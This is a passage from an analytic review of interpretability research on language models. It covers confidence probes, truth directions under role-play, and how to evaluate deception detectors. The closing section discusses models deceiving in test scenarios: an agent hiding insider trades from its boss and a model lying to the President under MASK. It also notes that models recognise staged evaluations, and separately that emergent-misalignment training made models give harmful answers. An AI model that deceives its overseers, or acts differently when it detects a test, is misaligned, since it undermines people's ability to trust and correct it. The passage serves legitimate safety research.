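which can be far from zero even when w and v are perpendicular. What orthogonality does establish is narrower. Moving the activations along v leaves the reading of the probe w unchanged in that layer, so an experimenter can raise or lower the stated confidence there without altering the accuracy estimate.

To check for hidden overlap, Miao and Ungar found ten directions for each quantity and removed one set at a time from the activations. Without the accuracy directions, the confidence probe kept 96 to 99 per cent of its R², and without the confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96 per cent. The highest correlation they found between combinations of the two sets was 0.40. These results are better evidence than the cosine, and they indicate that the two quantities are weakly related but mostly separate.

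They also report a "reasoning contamination effect". When a single prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution, the direction from low to high confidence pointed away from the direction from low to high accuracy, with a cosine as low as −0.63. The cosine was as high as +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence. The name seems wrong, because the joint prompt asks for the rating first and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The effect may be real, but it must come from expecting to solve the problem, or from the wording.

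Miao and Ungar corrected the stated numbers by using the accuracy probe to estimate how likely the model was to solve each problem, then steering the model until it stated roughly that number. On a set of mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 per cent for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. These gains are large, but they come from the probe's estimates, which software could have printed without steering the model. The probe had learned from the correct answers to a separate set of questions. The steering direction came from prompts that mostly told the model how confident to be, for instance to assume it was probably wrong. It may therefore represent compliance with an instruction to sound sure or unsure rather than the model's usual way of choosing a number.

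### Parts of the model that raise the number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that make stated confidence too high. They used two small 3-billion-parameter assistants, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence in that answer from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the correct one, left the rest of the conversation unchanged, and asked for the confidence again.

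They measured the change using the raw scores a model gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities. They subtracted the average score for low numbers, such as 10 and 20, from the average for high numbers, such as 80 and 90. To find the responsible components, they kept only the cases where the model had been confident in its wrong answer and became much less confident when it saw the right one. They then estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the difference.

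In each network, fewer than 0.6 per cent of the connections, running mainly through the middle and late layers, were enough to reproduce at least 70 per cent of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74 to 79 per cent of the signal. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important components were the same across three sets of questions.

In all the cases chosen, the model favored its own wrong answer over the correct one, so the circuit may not add confidence indiscriminately. It could be detecting that an answer matches what the model would have predicted, which is useful evidence of correctness on subjects where the model is accurate but misleading on others.

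Weakening the circuit made the models' stated confidence better calibrated. On questions about obscure people and works, steering cut Qwen's calibration error from 0.49 to 0.11 and its Brier score from 0.43 to 0.13. For Llama, replacing the components' activations with an average cut the calibration error from 0.57 to 0.02. Its Brier score was still 0.16, which is what a model would get if it were right a fifth of the time and gave every answer a confidence of 0.2. Llama's stated confidence may therefore have become low across the board without getting any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

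Hedging in words seems to have a similarly simple basis. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a single direction governs how uncertain a model's wording is. This verbal uncertainty correlates only moderately with the model's semantic uncertainty, which measures how much the meanings of repeated answers vary. The mismatch between the two predicted hallucinations better than semantic uncertainty alone. Adjusting the direction as the model wrote reduced confident hallucinations in short answers by about 30 per cent. The model may not have made fewer mistakes, since hedging an error also removes it from the count of confident hallucinations.

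Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, offer an explanation of why models tend to express certainty. They gave the small model Qwen3-4B reasoning problems in which a conclusion was either necessary or merely possible, and broke its computation down into features, each of which responds to a particular kind of input. Many shared features supported an answer expressing certainty, while only a small set of dedicated features could override them and produce an uncertain one. The same small set was active when the model hedged, declined to answer or gave a low confidence score. On this account, a model expresses certainty unless these dedicated features override it, which would explain why it so often states a weak guess without qualification.

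### Confidence as readiness to commit

All of this work treats a stated confidence as an estimate of the chance that an answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) proposes instead that the number mainly reflects how committed the model is to its answer.

His design borrows from experiments in which a rat chooses between two ports based on a smell, then either waits for a reward or gives up and starts again. The model first answers a question. In a separate exchange, it gets the question and its answer again and rates how likely the answer is to be correct. In a third, it gets both again and must either give the answer to an imaginary user or abstain. The rating prompt doesn't mention this later choice.

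Kumaran compared the ratings with a measure based on the probabilities of the answer options. If ℓᵢ is the raw score of option i, the probability assigned to the chosen option c is

exp(ℓ_c / T) / Σ exp(ℓᵢ / T)

where T is a constant fitted on other questions to improve calibration. He then calculated how well each measure predicted the later choice and how well it predicted correctness, and took the difference:

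decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstaining − AUROC for correctness

He first tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, without written reasoning, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Confidence ratings in words predicted correctness poorly, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the option probabilities. The ratings predicted the model's later choice to answer or abstain better than they predicted correctness in all eight combinations of model and question set, by 0.05 to 0.26. For the option probabilities, this gap was close to zero in most cases. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern in 15 of 16 combinations. Across all tests, including versions with numerical ratings and a less cautious abstention prompt, the average gap for stated confidence was 0.16.

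The gap by itself doesn't show that ratings measure commitment. If a model abstained whenever its rating was below 0.7, the rating would perfectly predict whether it answered, and would predict correctness less well even if it were only an estimate of correctness. Kumaran recognises this, so he subtracted from each rating whatever the option probabilities could predict about it and tested the remainder. He also did the reverse, subtracting from the option probabilities whatever the ratings could predict and testing what was left.

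| What remains | Median AUROC for correctness | Median AUROC for the later choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, minus what option probabilities predict | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Option probabilities, minus what stated confidence predicts | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The remainder of the stated confidence did not reliably predict correctness, but it still predicted whether the model would commit. Kumaran takes this as evidence of a separate commitment component. He argues that if ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor commitment.

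That holds only if the noise affects the rating and not the choice. Suppose the rating is t + e, where t is the evidence for the answer and e is the error in the model's assessment of itself, and suppose the model abstains when t + e is low. Subtracting t leaves e, which will predict abstention but not correctness. Similarly, a student who overrates her grasp of history will report high confidence in her history answers and also hand them in. She is acting on a mistaken estimate, without any separate urge to commit, and we would expect her results to show the same pattern as Kumaran's table.

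The similarity of the prompts may also contribute. In both the rating and the choice, the model judges an answer it has been shown, and the two prompts begin with the same words, whereas the option probabilities are taken as the model answers. A better test would raise the penalty for a wrong answer before asking for the rating. The rating should fall if it reflects readiness to commit, but stay the same if it estimates correctness.

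Kumaran probed Gemma 4's activations at the token right after the answer, the counterpart of the line break in the earlier study. Even before the abstention prompt appeared, a probe could predict with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the figures were 0.68 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the signal appears once there is an answer to evaluate. The answers also fell into two distinct groups along the decision direction. The smaller group contained 15.7 per cent of the answers, and the model went on to abstain on almost the same share, 15.3 per cent.

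The directions for the decision and for correctness were again perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01. The two quantities were still correlated, since Gemma 4, like every other model in the study, abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 along the part of the stated-confidence direction that does not overlap with the direction for option probabilities. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained to begin with. He could not run the same test on Gemma 3, where the two directions overlapped heavily (cosine of about 0.80). The directions may therefore be cleanly separable only in some models.

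The experiments are good evidence that the rating and the decision to answer draw on a common state, which forms right after the answer and correlates only loosely with correctness. It is less clear whether to call that state commitment or a poor self-estimate. This matters because, on commitment accounts of assertion, a speaker takes responsibility for what she says, so a signal of readiness to stand behind a sentence would be closer to assertoric force than an estimate of its truth is. But every answer in these experiments was a reply to a plain question, so they can't show how the signal behaves when a model writes a line for a character.

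### Missing knowledge or a faulty readout

Miao and Ungar conclude that bad stated confidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". A survey by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, helps make this precise. A model computes its token probabilities from its activations, and the meanings of its answers depend on those probabilities. Each step can lose information about uncertainty but can't add any. For example, a model may give the same wrong answer to a mathematics problem every time while its activations still show signs of doubt.

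There is good evidence that information about whether an answer is correct is lost somewhere before the model states its confidence. Probes predict correctness better than the stated number does, and so do option probabilities in models that answer without reasoning. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that activations can reveal that a calculation is running on corrupted input, while the stated confidence is little more than a yes-or-no check on whether the result looks plausible.

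However, most of the "hidden knowledge" that probes seem to uncover is already present in the model's output probabilities, which are just badly calibrated, according to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026). After correcting the calibration, probes gained only 0.008 to 0.076 in AUROC. Similarly, Kumaran's correctness probe for Gemma 4 did about as well as the option probabilities and the two kinds of rating combined. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and Ovsjanikov, 2026) adds that models can use this evidence. On simple perception and memory tasks, the scores of the answer options behaved like a graded measure of evidence, and the models withheld their weaker answers almost optimally. So the information often reaches the token probabilities but is lost when the model has to express it in words or as a number.

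But the phrase "not a knowledge deficit" is too strong. An R² of 0.55 leaves nearly half of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and an AUROC of 0.66 means that the probe ranks a wrong answer above a right one about a third of the time. Stated confidence is worse than it needs to be, but even a perfect readout would miss many mistakes, because a linear probe can find little trace of them.

This evidence comes from a narrow range of models. The overconfidence circuit was found in models of 3 billion parameters, with a partial check at 7 billion, and the orthogonality result in models of 7 to 8 billion, most of them released in 2024 or earlier. Gemma 4, at 31 billion, is the largest model whose activations Kumaran examined, and he studied larger models only through their behaviour. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence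 with token probabilities and semantic entropy across 30 models from three families. Stated confidence matched these measures weakly on average but more closely in stronger base models, which suggests that the mismatch could shrink with scale. But post-training as an assistant often raised stated confidence and worsened its calibration.

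## What happens to a model's representation of truth in role-play and fiction

In nearly all the experiments on stated confidence, the models answered plain questions. A model playing Aristotle will say that the Sun goes round the Earth, although it gives the modern answer when asked outside the role. If its activations still mark the sentence as false while it is in character, a probe could separate the character's lines from what the model represents as true. If the activations change to match the character's claims, the probe will score Aristotle's astronomy as true and fail in the case where a reader needs it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, report that the activations do change. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, report that they hardly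 change under most kinds of role-play.

### Finding a truth direction

Both studies build on *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which looked for truth directions in LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It mainly used short, uncontroversial statements: a city is in a certain country, a Spanish word has a certain meaning, one number is larger than another. Statements in each set followed the same template, so they differed little except in the items they mentioned and whether they were true.

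To find where a model keeps information about a statement's truth, researchers gave it two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada", with the label left blank. They then replaced its activations, one token and one layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and measured how far each swap pushed the model towards "TRUE". Swaps at the city's name had an effect, as expected, and so did swaps at the end of the sentence, where the model has processed the whole statement but hasn't begun to label it.

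Marks and Tegmark then averaged these end-of-sentence activations over the true statements and subtracted the average over the false ones:

θ = μ_true − μ_false

After centring the data, they computed θᵀx for each new statement, where x is the statement's activations, and classified the statement as true if the result was positive. In the two larger models, probes fitted only to number comparisons classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly, so the direction was not specific to one subject. Steering also worked across subjects. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding a direction found with cities to the activations for false statements about Spanish words closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's verdicts on false and true statements. Subtracting it from the activations for true statements closed 97 per cent of the gap in the opposite direction.

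### Truth, likelihood and common opinion

The truth direction carries more than likelihood, although true sentences also tend to be likely ones. Marks and Tegmark tested this by taking text that is neither true nor false and ending it with either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. A probe trained to distinguish the two endings did worse than chance at separating true from false on some sets of statements, especially where likelihood and truth diverge. For instance, after "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gives France a higher probability than any other country, which makes the sentence false. Yet steering the 13-billion-parameter model along the likelihood direction closed 70 per cent of the gap from false to true, and Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain why.

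They also concede that the direction could represent "commonly believed" rather than "true", because their statements were all uncontroversial. If so, setting a role-play in Aristotle's day, when most people agreed with him about the Sun, might change the model's activation along that direction without changing what the model represents as true.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had raised similar objections to earlier probes. According to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), Levinstein and Herrmann showed that those probes failed on negated statements, even when the training data included negations. One of the probes relied on coherence, searching without labels for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. Common opinion also passes this test, because if most people believe a sentence, most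 people disbelieve its negation. The beliefs of a person mentioned in the text might pass it too.

A model can represent a character's beliefs separately from the facts, at least when it reads about the character. Schouten and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Zhu, Zhang and Wang in which linear probes could recover both what the main character of a short third-person story believed and what was true. The experiment did not cover role-play, where the model has to speak as the character.

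Experiments by Schouten and colleagues show that truth probes depend heavily on context. They placed premises before a statement and measured how its score changed in models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Some change is desirable, since "The children are wet" should become more probable after "Four children are playing in some water." In LLaMA 2 7B, one probe gave answers to school science questions an average probability of 0.50 without premises. With relevant premises, the average rose to 0.78 for right answers and fell to 0.24 for wrong ones. But replacing the premises with random characters moved the scores about as much as the real premises had, and unrelated sentences moved them nearly as much. Fitting the probe on statements with premises roughly halved the problem.

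Schouten and colleagues also compared a base model, OLMo 7B, with its assistant version. In the later layers, the assistant's probe scores depended more on whether the context called a premise correct or incorrect. They suggest that post-training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even where its own evaluation differs. If so, a few false statements early in a conversation could shift a probe's scores for statements that depend on them.

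### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, worked mainly with the assistant version of Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, balanced so that "yes" was right half the time. For each question, they presented both answers as if the model had already given them, and recorded its activations at the word "Yes" or "No", so they could also examine answers the model would not have chosen. They then fitted a linear probe that scores each pair of question q and answer a. The score, φ(q, a), is high if the answer looks factual.

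Their margin score adds up, over all questions, the difference between the right answer a⁺ and the wrong one a⁻:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Suppose the answer "No" to "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, so the question contributes 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, it contributes −3. A negative total margin means the probe now places the false answers further towards the factual side than the true ones.

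One short prompt was enough to make the margin negative. In it, the user says that it is opposite day and asks for reversed answers. Two examples follow, including one in which the model places the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. After this prompt, Gemma's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent, and the probe's scores also reversed.

The probe was probably tracking which answer was appropriate, rather than detecting a loss of physics knowledge in Gemma. Post-training makes the appropriate answer nearly always the true one, so fitting a probe on plain questions can't separate the two. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new probe on plain and opposite-day questions together, labelling every answer by the real facts. The new probe had to classify "No, sound can't travel through a vacuum" as factual even when the game called for "Yes". They used this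 more robust probe for the main experiments that followed.

### Conversations that reverse the probe

They next took two conversations that Gemma had not written and inserted them into its context as if it had. One was a published exchange in which a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers asked their questions at successive points in each conversation. Gemma's accuracy, in per cent, shows how its answers changed:

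| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

The probe's scores changed in much the same way. The margin between true and false answers stayed roughly the same for general facts but turned negative for questions on the topic of the conversation, so the false answers scored as more factual than the true ones. This happened even though the probe had been fitted to withstand opposite day. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the model's layers, where a probe could first detect factuality, and persisted through the later layers.

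Some of the questions about consciousness, such as whether the model experiences qualia (the felt qualities of experience), have debatable "factual" answers. The chakra conversation mostly avoids this problem, and Gemma got every question about chakras wrong in it.

It made little difference who wrote the conversation. The scores shifted in a similar way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's side as closely as they could. Within the Gemma family, the 12-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern somewhat more weakly, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little reliable change, perhaps because it makes less use of long contexts.

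The most informative test was a script in which two copies of a language model argue opposite sides of whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. A lasting change of belief would not reverse with every message. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the model is playing, which fits the role-play account of dialogue agents.

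Leaving the role only partly restored the scores. The researchers added two messages to the end of the chakra conversation. The first told the model that it had been undergoing evaluation and asked it to review its replies, and in the second the model criticised those replies. The margin for chakra questions moved substantially towards the correct side but did not rise above zero. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8 per cent of those questions correctly.

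These reversals would also make it harder to control a model by steering. In a separate test, the researchers steered Gemma just before it answered, along a direction that normally makes it say "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it say "no" more often to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, steering had roughly the same effect as it did with no conversation.

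### Stories and fictional facts

Explicit fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues tried two conversations in which the model writes a science fiction story at the user's request. After a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, the scores for questions on the story's subject hardly changed. The scores changed more after a story about a language model that gains consciousness and has the same name as the model under test, but still far less than after the role-play conversations. The researchers suggest that models adapt less when the pretence is explicit.

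That may be right, but there were only two stories, and the questions also related to the fiction differently. Someone who asks about the Sun after a finished story is probably asking about the real Sun, whereas someone who asks a self-declared god about chakras is talking to the character. So the model might have represented the story's claims as true while writing them and stopped doing so when the user changed the subject. Reading the probe at sentences inside the story would help to distinguish these possibilities, as would asking whether people live in the Sun *in the story*.

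Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used single fictional statements instead of whole stories. Some came from well-known fiction, such as that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used made-up names that a model is unlikely to have met in training, such as that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates. The researchers put 100 such statements in front of a true one and asked 21 open models whether the true one was true, false or neither. They then calculated

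retraction rate = true statements accepted before but not after / true statements accepted before

For statements about city locations, the median rate across models was 0.27 after familiar fiction and just over 0.5 after the made-up names. For word definitions, it was 0.34 after familiar fiction and between 0.49 and 0.67 after the made-up names.

Dies and colleagues treat these retractions as instability in the models' beliefs. But a hundred unexplained lines about places that don't exist also strongly suggest that the quiz is set in an invented world, where a fact about the real world might well be "neither". A model could answer on that basis without losing any knowledge of geography. Bikini Bottom may be less disruptive because the model already associates the name with a particular fiction, but the experiment can't show this.

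They also tested the models' activations by refitting a truth probe with the fictional or made-up statements labelled as true. The new probes rejected fewer than 2 per cent of the true city statements that the original had accepted, fewer than 4 per cent of the medical ones and fewer than 8 per cent of the definitions. The researchers changed only the probe's labels in this test and did not place the model in a fictional context, so these low percentages are not evidence that its representation of truth stays stable in role-play.

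### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon and colleagues studied 15 historical personas whose false beliefs are well documented. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a Renaissance advisor. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 false claims that the person would probably have accepted. Darwin's included "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", which reflects the Victorian theory that light needs a medium. Another 120 claims on matching topics were false and would have seemed false to the person too. If a role changes what a model represents as true, then when the model plays Darwin, its representation of the aether claim should shift toward true more than its representations of the matched claims do.

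The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, with Qwen 3 8B as a smaller comparison. The researchers changed the models in five ways:

| Method | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Told the model who the character is, when he or she lived, how the character speaks and what the character can't know |
| Biographical examples | Gave up to 32 first-person questions and answers that fit the character without giving a name |
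| Persona fine-tuning | Trained the model on 300 answers written in character |
| Character training | Wrote a short constitution describing the character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer answers that fit it, then trained it on self-descriptions in the character's voice |
| Emergent misalignment | Trained the model on bad medical advice, after which it also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects |

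Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow kind of training. Sturgeon and colleagues included it as a comparison that involves no historical character. After the training, a judging model classed 6 per cent of Llama's answers to open-ended questions as misaligned, up from none.

The researchers read the probe at the last token of each statement, which they placed in a message from the user. Fine-tuning can turn the truth direction itself, so they refitted the probe for each fine-tuned model. To compare models, they rescaled the scores so that the average false statement in a reference set stood at 0 and the average true one at 1:

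calibrated score = (score − average of false) / (average of true − average of false)

After persona fine-tuning, Llama answered as the character in 98.4 per cent of replies to questions about its identity. But the score for false claims that the character would have believed rose by only 0.05 on the calibrated scale, from about 0.38, already well above the reference falsehoods, to 0.43. True claims that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe, fitted on plain facts, may capture something else when it scores plausible but outdated ideas.

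Prompting had a small, selective effect. Assigning a role generally lowered the probe's raw scores, but less for the character's false beliefs than for the matched claims. With the system prompt, this held for all 15 personas, though the scores for the two kinds of claim remained close.

With biographical examples, some of the effect on Llama depended little on the particular person. The right person's biography produced a gap of 0.88 between the two kinds of claim, facts from other personas' lives produced a gap of 0.67, and neutral encyclopedia facts produced a gap of 0.33. The effect of these unrelated facts looks much like the sensitivity to irrelevant context that Schouten and colleagues found. In Qwen, only the right person's biography produced a positive gap.

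A separate probe distinguished false claims that a persona would have believed from false claims it would have rejected, with 95.2 per cent accuracy. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, and the truth probe gave the two kinds of claim nearly the same average score. A model could therefore represent what Darwin would say without representing it as any closer to true. However, the separate probe may detect obsolete science rather than anything specific to Darwin.

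### Standing by a claim

A probe score doesn't show how the model responds when someone objects, so Sturgeon and colleagues ran a challenge test adapted from earlier work on implanted facts. They wrote the false claim into the conversation as the model's own previous reply, followed by the user's objection: "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judging model classified whether the next reply still affirmed the claim. In a companion test, the model answered a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether it used the claim in its reasoning.

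The headline results for Llama were:

| Training | Shift in probe score | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The shifts measure different things. For persona fine-tuning and emergent misalignment, they show how far false claims rose. For character training, the figure shows how much more the character's false beliefs rose than the matched claims did, and it comes from an earlier layer, layer 30. That layer is a doubtful choice because the original model's probe performed no better than chance in layers 24 to 30 when the researchers presented ordinary test statements in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe worked well, the figure for character training was +0.201, and persona fine-tuning scored −0.029 on the same measure. The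 three methods stay in the same order, but character training may be closer to emergent misalignment than the table suggests.

Darwin's modesty alone cannot explain how rarely the models defended false claims after persona fine-tuning. The prompt describes him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so a good imitation might give way when experts disagree. But when a claim was true and their character accepted it, the fine-tuned models defended it 65 per cent of the time. The real Darwin could not have known which of his beliefs would later turn out to be wrong, so he would have defended the true and false ones about equally if he was equally sure of them. The difference must come largely from information the model has and Darwin lacked. The models also often withdrew the false claim while still speaking in character. This is good behavioural evidence that a role can change how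 a model speaks without changing its knowledge.

Character training had a stronger effect. These models stood by the character's false beliefs 62 per cent of the time but by the matched claims only 13.5 per cent of the time, so they had not just become more likely to stand by any claim. They also denied modern truths unknown to the character 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. On commitment accounts of assertion, these models have begun to commit to the character's claims as well as recite them.

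It is harder to say what happened inside these models. The truth directions before and after character training had an average cosine similarity of only 0.40, so the probe read quite different directions in the two models. The original probe also showed the rise in the character's false beliefs, but not the fall in modern truths.

Emergent misalignment produced the largest shifts. The +0.28 comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them, whereas neutral statements changed little. The 56 per cent covers false statements in all 13 categories tested. The misaligned Llama defended these statements more often than ordinary truths, which it defended only 35 per cent of the time.

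Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes how the model represents the world. However, many of their test statements are value judgements, such as that Stalin was a great leader, and a probe that scores these as truer may be detecting approval rather than truth. The results for atrocity denial are more convincing because those statements concern historical facts.

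Across the personas, a claim's probe score was only loosely related to whether the model defended it. The fine-tuned models defended roughly 7 per cent of claims with a probe score one standard deviation below the mean and 27 per cent of those one standard deviation above it. A probe can therefore supplement the challenge test but is a poor substitute for it.

### Facts that training implants

The challenge test comes from *Believe It or Not* (2025), in which Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept invented facts and measured how deeply the models had absorbed them. These false claims do not belong to any character. Sturgeon and colleagues summarise the findings as showing that a model can come to treat an implanted fact much like genuine knowledge, but that implanted claims remain brittle if they contradict basic knowledge of the world.

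So ordinary fine-tuning can change what a model treats as true, and the small shift after persona fine-tuning can't be due to a general limit of the technique. The difference may come from how the training text is framed. A model can predict examples that all come from Darwin by learning how he talks, but when many texts present a claim as fact, the easiest way to predict them may be to represent the claim as true. The content may also matter, because the persona examples were mostly general conversation, on subjects such as memorable smells, rather than repeated claims about the aether. One could test the effect of framing directly by training two copies of a model on the same false claims, written in Darwin's voice for one copy and stated as plain fact for the other.

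### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Gemma's scores reversed after a conversation about chakras, yet Llama's hardly moved when it became Darwin. The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the role | A conversation in which the model has already taken a position on the topic | A description, a set of biographical facts or training |
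| Where the probe reads | "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply | The end of a full statement in the user's message |
| Topics | The model's consciousness; chakras | Outdated beliefs about science, history and society |
| Models | Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters | Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B |
| Measure | Whether right answers outscore wrong ones | How far false claims move, alone or relative to matched ones |

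The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because in both, taking on a role left some of what the model represents as true unchanged. Gemma's scores for general facts also held steady, and only its scores for claims about the conversation's topic reversed. A system prompt that introduces Darwin contains no argument for the aether, so in that respect claims about the aether are more like Gemma's general facts than like the claims about chakras.

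Model size alone doesn't explain these results. Larger Gemma models changed more than smaller ones, but Llama, which is larger than any of them, hardly changed. Whether the model wrote the conversation itself also doesn't matter much. When Sturgeon and colleagues rescored their statements in the model's own turn, their results did not change significantly, so the difference between the user's turn and the model's is unlikely to be the cause.

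They still read activations at the end of a whole statement, however, rather than at a one-word answer. Unlike the aether sentence, "Yes" has content only as a reply to a question, so activations there may reflect how well the reply suits the conversation. Fitting the probe on opposite-day examples trains it to discount one explicit instruction to answer falsely, but it could still respond to subtler signs that a false answer is expected. If so, Gemma might have kept an accurate representation of chakras somewhere the probe did not measure.

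The other main explanation is the conversation itself. By the end of the chakra script, the model has apparently made several false claims, and Schouten and colleagues' results suggest that assistants tend to represent earlier assertions as true. The argument between two copies of the model complicates this explanation, because the scores still follow the current speaker when both positions are already in the context. Either the role matters as well as the claims, or the latest message outweighs the earlier ones.

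Neither study can separate the effects of the conversation, the topic and the token the probe reads, because all three changed together. A straightforward experiment could vary them separately. Llama could argue for the aether as Darwin over many turns, while Gemma received only a short prompt describing a spiritual teacher, and the researchers could probe both kinds of token in each model. If Llama's scores reversed and Gemma's did not, the conversation would be responsible. If, within one conversation and one model, the scores reversed at "Yes" but not at the end of the full statement, the model would be representing what suits its role separately from what is true.

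## Whether a model represents that a scene is invented

Even a perfect truth probe could not show whether a sentence belongs to a story. It should give the magnet sentence the same score whether the physics teacher or a novelist's narrator says it. It should also give low scores to both "Dr Watson lives in Baker Street" and a witness's lie in court, although only the first is fiction. To represent that a scene is invented, a model needs a further state that is present for both true and false sentences in a story, but not for lies or mistakes in ordinary conversation.

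A model also could not tell whether a scene is invented from its probability alone. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found that language models often contain linear "modal difference vectors", which separate sentences about probable, improbable and impossible events. These would help to identify a story about people living inside the Sun as fiction. But fiction also describes ordinary events, such as Murdoch's second lieutenant pottering in a garden, and newspapers report improbable events every day.

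In a test, the tester may invent a company, its staff and their emails, and intend the model to treat them as real. A model that recognizes the scene as invented may still answer sincerely, as a medical student does when an exam asks about an imaginary patient. "This is a story", "I am playing a part" and "someone is testing me" are therefore different things for a model to represent, though they are often hard to separate in experiments.

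### Lying or acting

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough clearly deceptive and clearly honest examples to test a deception detector, a method for telling when an AI system is deliberately trying to create a false belief. One reason is that many supposed examples come from scenarios that the model may take as fiction.

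Some of their examples come from MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie under pressure. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, which would count as dishonest under MASK because it contradicts the prompt. But Gemini also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as the narrator of a thriller might.

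Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to receive each MASK prompt in real use. For comparison, they also asked about prompts that real developers had written. All the models except Gemma 3 27B judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones, and larger, newer models generally judged them least plausible. Since asking whether a prompt is realistic invites doubt, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to have written each prompt. It guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer very often for MASK prompts but seldom for real ones.

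So these models can recognise staged scenarios when asked, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not consider whether a scenario is staged until someone asks. A prompt can also be unlikely in deployment without being fiction, so the first question doesn't show which frame the model applied. The thriller-style narration is better evidence of the frame because Gemini produced it unprompted.

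If Gemini took the prompt as a request for a scene, its false line to the President resembles an actor's and deceived nobody. A detector that did not flag the line would then be correct, but the benchmark would count this as an error. The same doubt applies to a well-known test in which a model plays a trading bot called Alpha, trades on inside information and hides this from its boss. The model may be deceiving the boss within a role-play without trying to deceive the person who wrote the prompt.

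In another case the model seems to have been following instructions. A user asked Gemma 3 a multiple-choice question, said that the right answer would help him build a weapon, and told it to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan. That explanation makes it unlikely that the wrong answer was meant to deceive him.

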